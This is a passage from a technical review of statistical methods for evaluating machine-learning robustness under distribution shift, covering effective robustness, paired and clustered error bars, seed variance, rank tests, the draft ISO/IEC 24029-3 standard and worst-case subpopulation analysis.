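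$$\mathrm{corr}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}},\, \mathrm{acc}^{s}_{\mathrm{OOD}}\big) + \lambda\Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2,$$

where $\mathrm{acc}^{s}_{\mathrm{OOD}}$ is accuracy on the weighted examples. The second term keeps the size of the subset near a chosen number $S$. The table gives the largest subsets for which the correlation across models was −0.3 or lower.

| OOD data | Examples | In the subset | Share |
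|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another source | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments (toxic or not) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour tissue, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Photographs from another collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tumour tissue, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Wildlife at a new camera site | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

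For the X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over all images and −0.60 over the 77% in the subset. The signs can differ because overall accuracy includes the other 23%. Suppose one model has higher ID accuracy than another, is 1 percentage point less accurate on the subset, and is 20 points more accurate on the remaining images. Its overall OOD accuracy is then higher by $0.77 \times (-1) + 0.23 \times 20 = 3.8$ points. Correlation measures how regular a relation is, not how steep, so a strongly negative correlation may involve only a small loss of accuracy, such as the 1 point here.

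A search for negative correlations will find some by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the examples with one set of models and computed the final correlation with others. Random subsets of the same size kept the positive correlation. Subsets of the most frequently misclassified images had correlations near zero, so OODSelect was not just collecting difficult or mislabelled cases. The X-ray subset is also somewhat medically coherent. A category of pleural disease appears in 68% of it, compared with 61% of all the images, and models that improved overall did worse on patients with pleural conditions.

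I find this only partly answers the objection, since the final models see the same images that the search selected.

A stronger test would define the subset by something clinicians can look up, such as pleural disease, and repeat the comparison on new patients. In the preprint, Salaudeen and colleagues describe the positive correlation as "often" an artifact of mixing different examples, but they softened this to "can be" in the conference abstract. Under either wording, OOD accuracy needs to be broken down by patient group or site, because the overall figure can improve while results get worse for a large group.

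### What the choice of reference models does

Effective robustness is a model's distance from a fitted line, so it changes when the line changes. Taori and colleagues fit their line to 78 standard models, which were trained on ImageNet without any method for improving robustness. Suppose another team tests models C and D on the same data but uses different reference models, and gets the flatter line $\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{OOD}) = 0.6 \cdot \mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{ID}) - 0.1$.

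| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| OOD accuracy | 78% | 64% |
| Effective robustness, first line | +1.5 points | +3.0 points |
| Effective robustness, second line | +0.8 points | −3.5 points |

Model D was the more robust of the two and is now the less robust, although neither model has changed a single prediction.

Real reference sets can differ in this way. On iWildCam-WILDS, networks pretrained on ImageNet follow a different line from networks trained from scratch, and weight decay, a setting that keeps a network's weights small, also seems to affect the line. A new pretrained network could therefore look unusually robust compared with networks trained from scratch but ordinary compared with other pretrained ones. On FMoW-WILDS, the two kinds of network share a line, so the choice of reference set matters less. Since most image models now start from pretraining, comparing them with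 a line fitted to networks trained from scratch mainly shows what pretraining adds.

Reference models can also be used to select the test images. ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, contains only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary images scored close to chance on this set, while accuracy rose steeply among the better models. They had to fit two lines that meet at ResNet-50's accuracy, because with a single straight line, a model's effective robustness would partly depend on whether it was more or less accurate than ResNet-50.

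A report of effective robustness should therefore name the reference models, give the fitted line and the range of ID accuracy it covers, and publish the ID and OOD accuracy of every model. Readers can then recompute effective robustness with a reference set that suits their own use, or compare the OOD accuracies directly.

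## How precise is a measured drop in performance?

Every accuracy reported so far comes from a limited sample, and another sample would have given a slightly different figure. A hospital that measures a 3-point drop could have tested other patients. A team that compares two kinds of model could also have used other hospitals, other datasets, or another random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. Each of these choices adds its own error, and a large sample of one, such as patients, does not make up for a small sample of another, such as hospitals.

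| What could have been different | Claims it affects | Interval or test |
|---|---|---|
| Test inputs | All | Paired standard error, McNemar's test, paired bootstrap |
| Hospitals, regions or periods | Claims about new ones | Clustered standard error, cluster bootstrap, t-interval on the groups' drops |
| Random seed | Claims about a training method | t-interval over retrained models |
| Datasets | Claims about a kind of model in general | Friedman test and post-hoc rank tests |

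### The same inputs, clean and corrupted

Suppose a classifier gets 1,800 of 2,000 clean inputs right. Corruption turns 100 right answers wrong and 40 wrong answers right, so accuracy falls from 90% to 87%, a drop of 3.0 points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends computing the standard error from the difference on each test item. With $b = 100$ answers lost, $c = 40$ gained and $n = 2000$,

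$$\hat\Delta = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{b+c}{n} - \hat\Delta^2\right)}.$$

This gives 0.59 points, and a 95% interval of 3.0 ± 1.96 × 0.59, or 1.85 to 4.15 points.

A tester who treats the two accuracies as independent gets a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{2000} + \frac{0.87 \times 0.13}{2000}},$$

or 1.01 points, and an interval from 1.0 to 5.0. That is too wide, because most inputs that are difficult when clean are also difficult when corrupted, and this shared difficulty cancels in the difference. Without the pairing, the tester would need about three times as many inputs for the same precision. Natural shifts rarely offer pairs, however. A shift gap between last year's patients and this year's compares different people, so the wider formula is the right one there.

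McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the drop. It ignores the 1,860 inputs whose answers stayed right or stayed wrong. If corruption made no difference to accuracy, each of the other 140 would be as likely to change in one direction as in the other, like 140 tosses of a fair coin. The test statistic is

$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{60^2}{140} \approx 25.7,$$

and chance alone would produce a value this large less than once in a million tests.

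When few answers change, testers can calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. *MRI-Eval* (2026), a test of language models' knowledge of MRI scanners, does this when fewer than 25 answers change. Model B from the opening comparison lost 15 right answers and gained 5, which gives an exact p-value of 0.041. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) found the exact version too cautious and the "mid-p" version better. Mid-p counts only half the probability of the observed split, which lowers the p-value here to 0.027.

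A low p-value shows only that noise did some harm, which few people would have doubted. It is usually more useful to know whether one model lost more than another. Model A lost 6 points and model B lost 1. To compare these drops, the tester subtracts B's change from A's on each record and calculates the standard error of those differences. The earlier table does not show which records changed for both models, but this standard error cannot exceed the sum of the two separate ones, 0.87 + 0.45 = 1.32 points. The 5-point difference is 3.8 times this maximum, so A's drop is clearly larger.

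The paired bootstrap gives an interval without a formula. The tester draws 2,000 inputs at random with replacement from the original 2,000, so some appear more than once and others not at all. Each input keeps both its clean and its corrupted result. The tester computes the drop for this sample, repeats the draw and the calculation several thousand times, and takes the range of the middle 95% of the drops. For accuracy, this interval is almost the same as the formula's, and Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary in such simple cases. It is useful for the c-statistic, rPC or effective robustness, which lack such a simple formula.

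Resampling the clean and corrupted results separately breaks the pairs and widens the interval again. Pairing also mattered when Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared two language models on 500 programming problems. One model stayed ahead throughout training, but an unpaired bootstrap showed no meaningful difference. With a paired bootstrap, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each model's answers over five consecutive checkpoints (saved versions of the model) raised this to 3.5.

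### Ten hospitals are not 2,000 patients

These calculations treat the 2,000 inputs as independent draws. Suppose they are patients from ten hospitals, 200 from each. Patients at one hospital share its instruments and procedures, so a fault may do more harm to all of them than to patients elsewhere. The intraclass correlation $\rho$ is the share of the total variance that lies between hospitals. With $m$ patients per hospital, it multiplies the variance of an average by the design effect:

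$$\mathrm{DE} = 1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

If $\rho = 0.05$, the design effect is $1 + 199 \times 0.05 = 10.95$. The 2,000 patients then give as much information about the average as 2,000/10.95, or about 183, independent patients. The standard error rises from 0.59 to 1.95 points. With the multiplier for ten groups (2.26 instead of 1.96), the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 7.4 points. This interval includes zero, so there may be no drop in the average hospital, despite the highly significant result from McNemar's test.

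More patients from the same hospitals would barely improve precision. With an intraclass correlation of 0.05, ten hospitals can never provide more precision than 10/0.05 = 200 independent patients, however many patients are sampled. Sampling 20 patients from each of 100 hospitals is equivalent to about 1,026 independent patients. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most intraclass correlations lie between 0 and 0.20. At 0.20, the sample from the ten hospitals is equivalent to only 49 independent patients.

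The correlation that matters here is that of the changes, not of the answers. A hospital with difficult patients has lower accuracy on both clean and corrupted records, and this cancels in the drop. Testers can avoid guessing $\rho$ by computing a clustered standard error from the data. Let $d_{ig}$ be the change for patient $i$ in hospital $g$: 1 for an answer lost, −1 for an answer gained and 0 otherwise. Miller's formula is then

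$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_g \Big(\sum_i (d_{ig} - \bar d)\Big)^2}.$$

When deviations within a hospital have the same sign, they add up before they are squared, which makes the clustered standard error larger. In Miller's data on accuracy, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one for a reading test with several questions on each passage, but only 1.10 times for another reading test.

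Related test examples should be resampled together, but such groups are easy to overlook. The 75 corrupted copies of each ImageNet validation image all come from one photograph, so the photograph is the unit to resample. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise resamples questions, keeping the different wordings of each one together. In MuViS-C, each test window starts one time step after the last, so neighbouring windows share nearly all their readings, and resampling them individually would make a confidence interval too narrow.

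The right unit, hospitals or patients, depends on the claim. If only these ten hospitals will use the model, the only sampling that matters is that of patients within each hospital. A claim about other hospitals needs the wider interval that comes from treating hospitals as the unit. A test on a single later year can't show how much the drop varies from year to year, however its rows are analyzed, because it includes only one year.

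The cluster bootstrap draws whole hospitals with replacement, keeps all their patients, and recomputes the drop each time. It works for any measure but fails when there are few hospitals. With three hospitals of equal size, one resample in 27 (3.7%) contains only the hospital with the smallest drop, and the same share contains only the hospital with the largest. Because a 95% interval cuts off only 2.5% of resamples at each end, it runs from the smallest of the three drops to the largest. If drops are distributed symmetrically across hospitals, all three fall on the same side of the true average a quarter of the time, so the interval's real coverage is 75%. With ten similar hospitals, it is about 90%.

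A t-interval on the ten hospitals' drops is a simple remedy when the hospitals are of similar size. Unequal sizes make some tests unreliable even with many groups. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) simulated regressions with 50 groups of very different sizes. Some tests designed for grouped data found effects far too often where none existed, while methods that leave out one group at a time made this error much less often.

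### Training the same model again

Each interval so far describes only one trained model. Retraining with another random seed gives a different model, which can have the same accuracy on ordinary test data but behave differently under shift. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. A developer then can't tell from the ordinary test which of these models would also do well on other distributions.

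To measure this, they trained 50 ResNet-50 networks that differed only in the seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on 300 million images, with different seeds and starting values for the new weights. The table gives each group's mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across models in brackets. The corruptions are those in ImageNet-C at their highest severity. ObjectNet is a set of photographs of objects in varied settings.

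| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

With 50,000 validation images, the sampling error of a 20% accuracy is about 0.2 points, so the 2.4-point spread on pixelated images comes from differences between the models. Two networks trained the same way would differ by more than 6.6 points about one time in twenty. A 5-point advantage on these images is therefore weak evidence that one design is better than another if each was trained only once. Ordinary accuracy did not help identify the better networks, because its correlation with accuracy on each corruption was too weak to distinguish from zero.

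D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in medical models. They fine-tuned ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease. The networks' performance varied more on images from a new type of camera than on the standard test set, and a statistical test suggested that the small number of new images (287) did not fully explain the difference (p = 0.007). The evidence was weaker for a model of skin conditions. Accuracy seemed to vary between seeds for some skin types, but only one type showed variation that was hard to explain by sampling (p = 0.03, among several types tested).

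Recent measurements still show this problem. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned an IBM Granite speech-recognition model six times with different seeds. The percentage of words transcribed wrongly differed between runs by at most 0.04 points on recordings like those used in training, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings from other speakers. The run with the lowest error on the familiar data had the highest error on Common Voice.

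Ginjala and colleagues also compared this variation with the usual error bar. For Black speakers, the worst-served group in another collection, error rates spanned 4.68 points across the six runs, while the 95% bootstrap interval for a single run was 1.76 points wide. They call the seed variation 2.7 times wider, but this probably understates the difference. The range of six values covers only about 2.5 standard deviations on average, while a 95% interval covers 3.9, so the ratio of standard deviations is closer to four.

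More test data do not reduce the variation between random seeds. When Ginjala and colleagues enlarged a set of accented speech from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the bootstrap interval for the ratio between the worst and best groups' error rates became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between seeds fell only from 1.27 to 1.22. Training on about twice as much speech, from more varied recordings, did reduce the seed's influence on most measures. Resampling whole speakers changed the intervals by only 3% to 4%, because the 8,998 recordings came from 6,048 speakers.

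The size of the seed effect depends heavily on the measure. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured the share of inputs for which formal verification can prove that small changes do not alter the prediction, and found a standard deviation of 28.8 points over ten seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found a milder effect in fine-tuned language models, where variation between training runs was about twice the usual error bar.

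Results for boosted trees also depend on the random seed, since these models often train each tree on a random subset of rows and columns. In Islam and Mohammed's retail-style forecasting problem, LightGBM's average percentage error ranged from 15.7% to 49.8% over eight seeds, and XGBoost's from 11.1% to 18.3%. Without the correction that prevents the collapse, CatBoost's error stayed between 89% and 93%, so the choice of seed did not explain its failure. When two models perform about equally well, the seed can also change which one scores higher. *With the Right Representation, Classical Machine Learning Rivals Deep Models* (2026) compared two XGBoost versions that predict how similar two mixtures smell. The higher-scoring version varied with the seed, and over five seeds their mean correlations with the true values were 0.7877 and 0.7879.

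Three seeds are rarely enough for a precise estimate. A 95% t-interval for the mean extends 2.5 standard deviations to each side with three seeds, 1.2 with five and 0.7 with ten. *Adaptive Observation Control for Active Visual Recognition* (2026) compared versions of an image classifier with three seeds each. One difference was −0.03 points, with an interval from −1.79 to 1.72, so either version could be better by more than 1.7 points.

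Intervals for test inputs are still needed after retraining because, as Wang points out, repeated runs on one fixed test set cannot measure the error from the choice of test items. If seeds and test items contribute independently, their variances add. With a seed standard deviation of 2.4 points and a sampling error of 0.59 points, the drop of a single trained model estimates the training method's average drop with a standard error of $\sqrt{2.4^2 + 0.59^2}$, or about 2.5 points. A hospital that buys one finished model can ignore the seed term if it tests that model and not an earlier version.

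### Ranks across datasets, and many tests at once

A claim that boosted trees are more robust than networks has to hold beyond one dataset. Errors in heart rate and in battery charge have no common unit, so many studies rank the models on each dataset and average the ranks. The Friedman test, familiar from MuViS-C, assumes that every ordering is equally likely if the models do not differ. For $k$ models, $N$ datasets and mean ranks $R_j$, its statistic is

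$$\chi^2_F = \frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{k} R_j^2 - \frac{k(k+1)^2}{4}\right).$$

For the nine models and nine datasets of MuViS-C, the mean ranks under corruption give a Friedman statistic of about 38. If the models did not differ in performance, the statistic would exceed 15.5 only 5% of the time.

This result only means that some models differ. The Nemenyi test then compares every pair, and calls two mean ranks different if they are further apart than

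$$\mathrm{CD} = q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}.$$

The constant $q$ adjusts for the number of pairs of models compared. It is 3.10 for nine models, which gives MuViS-C's critical difference of about four ranks. Halving this difference would take four times as many datasets. Leaving out models that nobody would use is an easier way to reduce it, since that lowers both $q$ and $k$.

Ranks discard the size of a difference. A model that is 1% worse on every dataset gets the same rank as one that is 50% worse, if no other model falls in between. Tests that use the size can give a different result. Brandt and colleagues used software that checks whether the data look normally distributed and then picks a test. For the average error under corruption, it picked the Friedman test and found p < 0.001. They also divided each error by that of a constant prediction. This doesn't change the ranks on any dataset,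 but the software then switched to analysis of variance, which compares the values themselves, and p rose to 0.069. The result depended on which test the software picked, which is a reason to choose the test in advance.

Counting each seed as a separate dataset makes the results of such tests look far stronger than they are. *With the Right Representation, Classical Machine Learning Rivals Deep Models* warns that its 25 results are not 25 independent datasets, because they come from five seeds on each of five splits of the same data.

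A study that runs many tests is also likely to find some differences by chance. Comparing every pair among nine models takes 36 tests. If no two models really differed and the tests were independent, there would be an 84% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, as *MRI-Eval* does for nine question categories. This keeps the chance of any false finding to at most 5%, but it misses many real differences when there are dozens of tests.

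The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than $0.05\,i/m$, where $i$ is its position, and counts it and all those before it as significant. If the tests are independent, at most 5% of the significant findings are false on average. Ginjala and colleagues used the method to test whether compressing the audio changed the gaps between groups of speakers. Two of seven comparisons remained significant, with effects in opposite directions. The method suits a search for weak spots among 75 corrupted test sets, where a few false alarms do little harm. Bonferroni is the better choice when even one false finding would be a serious problem.

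### The draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3

A measured drop often has to end in a decision about whether the model is robust enough. The International Organization for Standardization has drafted rules for this, in Part 3 of its series on the robustness of neural networks. The draft, which ISO (2025) sent out for comment in December 2025, groups statistical measures into five families:

| Family | What the tester measures | How the draft uses it |
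|---|---|---|
| Performance drops | Loss of performance under unexpected conditions | Threshold |
| Targeted tests | Share of cases that fail, such as outputs that change after a typo | Threshold |
| Separability | Estimated smallest change that alters a decision | Comparing models only |
| Reliability engineering | Violation probability, or the model's uncertainty | Threshold |
| Curvature | How simple the shape of the model's outputs is | Comparing models only |

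Testers must set each threshold before the assessment and justify it by the task and context. The draft counts a system as robust if the measured drop in performance is below the threshold, and its rules for targeted tests and violation probabilities also use the measured value. It does not require a confidence limit or a minimum number of test cases. It mentions confidence intervals only in an example about retraining a model on resampled data, which measures sensitivity to the training set and not the precision of a drop.

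Its suggestion to treat low entropy, meaning confident predictions, as a sign of robustness is doubtful for another reason. Hein and colleagues proved that ReLU networks can make predictions with nearly 100% confidence on inputs far from their training data.

The draft may still change. In June 2026, ISO's catalogue listed it as under development at the stage "Close of voting", which the Serbian standards body's entry for the draft dates to 28 April 2026. The draft covers only neural networks, but its rules for performance drops and targeted tests would work just as well for boosted trees.

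### Passing a threshold with confidence

With a threshold of 4 points, the classifier that lost 3.0 points counts as robust under the draft's rule. But a model whose true drop is exactly 4 points would pass about half the time, no matter how large the test is. The rule also gives anyone with a weak model a reason to use a small test. If the true drop is 5 points and individual answers vary as in the example, the model passes about 4% of the time with 2,000 inputs and about 30% with 200.

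Non-inferiority testing starts from the assumption that the true drop is at least as large as the threshold, and the model passes only if the data make this implausible. This means the upper confidence limit for the drop has to be below the threshold. The upper limit in the example is 4.15 points, so the model fails.

That figure is the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, which falls below the true drop in a nominal 2.5% of tests. A one-sided 95% limit raises that error rate to 5% and uses a multiplier of 1.645 instead of 1.96. The limit is then 3.97, and the model passes. Either level is acceptable, but testers need to choose one, along with the threshold, before they see the result. More data makes such a close call less likely. If the true drop is 3.0 points, about 5,400 inputs give the model an 80% chance of passing at the stricter 2.5% level.

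A statistically significant drop can still be acceptable, and a small test can fail to detect a serious one. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), which compares two networks that identify digestive diseases in images, makes the same point about differences between models. It tests whether the two networks are equivalent, meaning that the difference between them is within a set margin in either direction. The margin is 3 points because a physician reviews every output. A test for a drop needs a margin in only one direction, because better performance under noise is not a problem.

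Whether two versions of a system count as equivalent depends on the margin chosen. In *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of AI mathematics tutors, two versions differed by 2.1 points, with a 90% interval from −2.0 to 6.2. They count as equivalent with a margin of 10 points, which contains the whole interval, but not with a margin of 5.

ISO's draft also asks testers to compare the model's performance in each part of the intended domain with a threshold for that part. If a model must pass in every part, no correction for multiple tests is necessary, because a model that is too weak in one part can pass overall only by passing that part's test. But this requirement also makes a good model more likely to fail. With ten independent parts and an 80% chance of passing each, it passes all ten only 11% of the time, so each part needs a large sample.

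The unit of replication matters even more than the confidence level. If the 2,000 inputs are patients from the ten hospitals and the claim is about hospitals in general, the upper limit is 7.4 points at the stricter level and 6.6 at the looser one. The model then fails a 4-point threshold at both levels, and the tester needs data from more hospitals rather than from more patients at these ten.

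## How far could performance fall under shifts not yet observed?

A hospital usually has to approve a model before anyone can test it on next year's patients or at a new site. Yu and colleagues classify evaluation methods by whether they need labeled OOD data, unlabeled OOD data or none. Without any OOD data, a tester can still examine how the model's losses vary across the ID test set and calculate how performance would change if the mix of cases, or the inputs themselves, changed.

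This approach, called distributionally robust evaluation, takes two forms. The tester can choose a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of plausible distributions and find the worst expected loss within it, or choose an unacceptable loss $r$ and find the smallest shift that produces it:

$$\sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} R_Q(f) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \inf_Q \,\{ D(Q, P) : R_Q(f) \ge r \},$$

where $D$ measures the size of the shift. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every distribution within a given distance of $P$, both answers lie on the same curve, which plots the worst loss against the size of the shift.

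### The worst subpopulation

Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, define the set by the size of a subpopulation. A distribution $Q$ belongs to it if $P = aQ + (1-a)Q'$ for some other distribution $Q'$ and some $a \ge \alpha$, so $Q$ must describe at least a share $\alpha$ of today's cases. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the worst such subpopulation is the fifth of cases with the largest losses, and the worst-case loss is their mean. Finance calls this quantity conditional value-at-risk. If $\mu$ stands for the loss of a case, it equals

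$$W_\alpha = \inf_{\eta} \left\{ \eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}_P\big[\max(\mu - \eta,\, 0)\big] \right\},$$

and the best $\eta$ is the cutoff above which a case belongs to the worst share.

A classifier's worst-case error rate over subpopulations of a given size adds no information beyond its ordinary error rate unless the tester restricts which subpopulations count. If a model misclassifies 200 of 2,000 patients, the worst 400 patients are those 200 plus any 200 others, so the worst-case error rate is 50%. Every model with 10% errors gets the same result, however its errors are distributed. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved a similar result in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* for sets of distributions defined by a large class of distance measures. As long as the worst-case error rate stays below 100%, it ranks models exactly as the ordinary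 error rate does.

Li and colleagues therefore let only chosen variables $V$ shift, such as age and race. They replace each patient's loss with $\mu(V)$, the average loss among patients with the same values of $V$. In a hypothetical example with five equally large age groups, model E misclassifies 10% of every group, while model F misclassifies 5% of four groups and 30% of the fifth. Both models have an overall error rate of 10%, but if only the age mix can change, the error rate on the worst 20% of patients is 10% for model E and 30% for model F.

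Adding more variables to $V$ moves the answer back towards 50%, because in the extreme each patient forms a separate group that the model gets entirely right or entirely wrong. The method assumes that the average loss among patients with the same $V$ stays the same in the new setting. A new glucose monitor could break that assumption, and the true loss could then exceed the estimated worst case.

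The tester still has to choose $\alpha$. For a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, Li and colleagues suggest using the size of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over, which is 5% of the data. The tester can instead set a maximum acceptable loss and report the smallest subpopulation size for which the worst-case loss stays within it. If the limit is 20% errors, model F meets it for all subpopulations that contain at least a third of patients, and model E meets it for subpopulations of any size.

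Testers observe losses but not $\mu(V)$, so Li and colleagues fit a second model that predicts the loss from $V$. They fit it on part of the data, use it to flag the share of the remaining patients with the highest predicted losses, and correct its predictions with the losses observed there. The result is roughly the average observed loss among the flagged patients. They split the data because a group chosen and measured on the same patients would have high losses partly by chance. The estimate can still be too low if the second model flags the wrong patients. It is also imprecise for small groups. With 2,000 patients and $\alpha = 5\%$, it is based on about 100 patients.

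### A sepsis model and the tests that doctors order

Letting the whole patient mix shift can answer the wrong question. The worst case may turn out to be a much older population, when the real worry is that doctors at another hospital order different tests. Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, let the tester hold some variables $C$ constant while the distribution of $V$ given $C$ changes. They look for the selection rule $h$, with values between 0 and 1, that gives the highest loss:

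$$\sup_h \; \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[h(V,C)\, \mu(V,C)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[h(V,C) \mid C\big] = \alpha.$$

The constraint takes the same share of patients from every combination of the constant variables, so their distribution stays as it was.

They applied this to a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, trained to diagnose sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) from emergency department records. They held demographics and disease status constant and let the pattern of ordering a laboratory test change. They then checked the estimates against a second hospital with similar patients, where doctors ordered the test for 23% of patients instead of 11%. In the estimates, the ordering rate reached 23% in the worst 39% of patients. The model's actual accuracy at the second hospital was close to the estimate for that share and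 well inside its 95% confidence interval.

That result is encouraging, but it comes from one hospital, and Subbaswamy and colleagues needed that hospital's ordering rate to know which share to look at. They also found that accuracy fell as test orders became less closely tied to disease, so the model should do worse at hospitals where doctors test widely, although doubling the ordering rate did little harm. A second model, trained to withstand such changes, was significantly more accurate only when the worst subpopulation contained at most 10% of patients.

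Two models with the same error rate can get different results because the score depends on where the errors fall. Accuracy is a poor choice of score here because only 2.1% of the patients had sepsis, so a program that never diagnoses it is right 97.9% of the time. The share of patients with sepsis is the same in every subpopulation, so the program's accuracy is too, and it would look perfectly stable. A loss that penalizes missed cases heavily would at least show that the program is useless.

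Li and colleagues argue that the proof behind this estimator is wrong because it treats the cutoff $\eta$ as a separate unknown, whose estimation error could bias the result. The practical effect is probably small, because the derivative of the expression for $W_\alpha$ with respect to $\eta$ is $1 - P(\mu > \eta)/\alpha$. This is zero at the correct cutoff, so a slightly wrong cutoff barely changes the result.

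### The smallest harmful shift

Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, start from a statistical finding, such as a positive treatment effect, and ask how small a shift could reduce it to zero. They measure the shift by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\|P) = \mathbb{E}_Q[\ln(dQ/dP)]$, which is zero for identical distributions and has the nat as its unit. The s-value is $e^{-D}$ for the smallest such divergence $D$. A value near 1 means that a tiny shift is enough, and a value of 0 means that no reweighting of the data can do it. For the mean of a variable $T$, the calculation reduces to a search over one number:

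$$s = \inf_\lambda \; \mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\lambda T}\big].$$

Their example is Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets with the same regression slope (0.5) and p-value (0.002). The s-values of the slopes are 0.465, 0.63, 0 and 0. If only the distribution of the input can shift, the first s-value falls to 0 but the second stays at 0.63, because the points in the second dataset lie on a curve and the slope depends on which part of the curve the data cover.

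Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, apply the same idea to a model's loss $L$. Their stability measure is the smallest divergence that raises the expected loss to $r$:

$$I_r = \inf_Q \{ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\|P) : \mathbb{E}_Q[L] \ge r \} = \sup_\lambda \left\{ \lambda r - \ln \mathbb{E}_P\big[e^{\lambda L}\big] \right\}.$$

For an error rate, the calculation is short. To raise errors from 10% to 20% with the least divergence, every misclassified case gets twice its old weight and every correct one gets 8/9 of it. This gives

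$$I_{0.2} = 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.1} + 0.8 \ln\frac{0.8}{0.9} \approx 0.139 - 0.094 = 0.044 \text{ nats}.$$

This formula uses only the model's 10% error rate, so the objection to the unrestricted worst case applies here too. That objection also undermines Gupta and Rothenhäusler's rule of thumb, drawn from experience, that s-values above 0.6 are a sign of instability. For a model with 10% errors, the s-value is exactly 0.6 when the limit is 50% errors and higher for any stricter limit, so with any limit below 50% the rule would flag every such model.

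The remedy is again to let only chosen variables shift. If only the age mix changes, model F reaches 20% errors when the age group it predicts poorly grows from 20% to 60% of patients, a divergence of 0.38 nats. No change in the age mix can raise model E's error rate to 20%.

| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Errors overall | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in the worst 20%, any patients | 50% | 50% |
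| Errors in the worst 20%, only the age mix shifts | 10% | 30% |
| Shift needed for 20% errors, any reweighting | 0.044 nats | 0.044 nats |
| Shift needed for 20% errors, only the age mix shifts | impossible | 0.38 nats |

The restriction also changed the ranking of real models. Namkoong and colleagues trained three classifiers on a 2015 health survey of low-income Americans to predict who had recently visited a doctor. They set the limit at a 44% error rate, about three times LightGBM's, and let ten variables shift, including employment and the number of home visits by health workers. The third column below comes from applying the error-rate formula to the classifiers' test errors.

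| Model | Test error | Shift needed, any reweighting | Shift needed, ten variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 14.87% | 0.244 nats | 0.638 nats |
| Logistic regression | 15.03% | 0.240 nats | 0.965 nats |
| Random forest | 15.29% | 0.234 nats | 0.709 nats |

LightGBM ranks first under unrestricted reweighting, because it has the lowest test error, but last under the restriction. In the surveys of the following years, LightGBM's performance did fall substantially while the other two models held up, because it had relied too much on home visits, whose distribution changed a lot. But logistic regression and the random forest did about equally well in those years despite their different scores, and Namkoong and colleagues concede that the measure may be too conservative for such fine comparisons. The results also come from one dataset and one boosted-tree model, so they are weak evidence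 about boosted trees in general.

Large limits are hard to assess when losses have no upper bound, as with squared errors, because the stability measure then depends on rare, very large losses. If losses have a roughly exponential tail and the limit is four times the mean, the estimation error shrinks only as about $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the sample size, so halving it takes 16 times as much data. Namkoong and colleagues proved that no other estimator avoids this problem.

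### Changing the inputs as well as the weights

Reweighting can make existing records more or less common, but it cannot create a reading that no patient in the data had. Blanchet, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis*, combine both kinds of change through optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. Each record starts with inputs $\hat{x}$ and weight 1. With one of their two penalties on weights, changing these to $x$ and $w$ costs

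$$\theta_1\, w\, \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \theta_2\, (w \ln w - w + 1),$$

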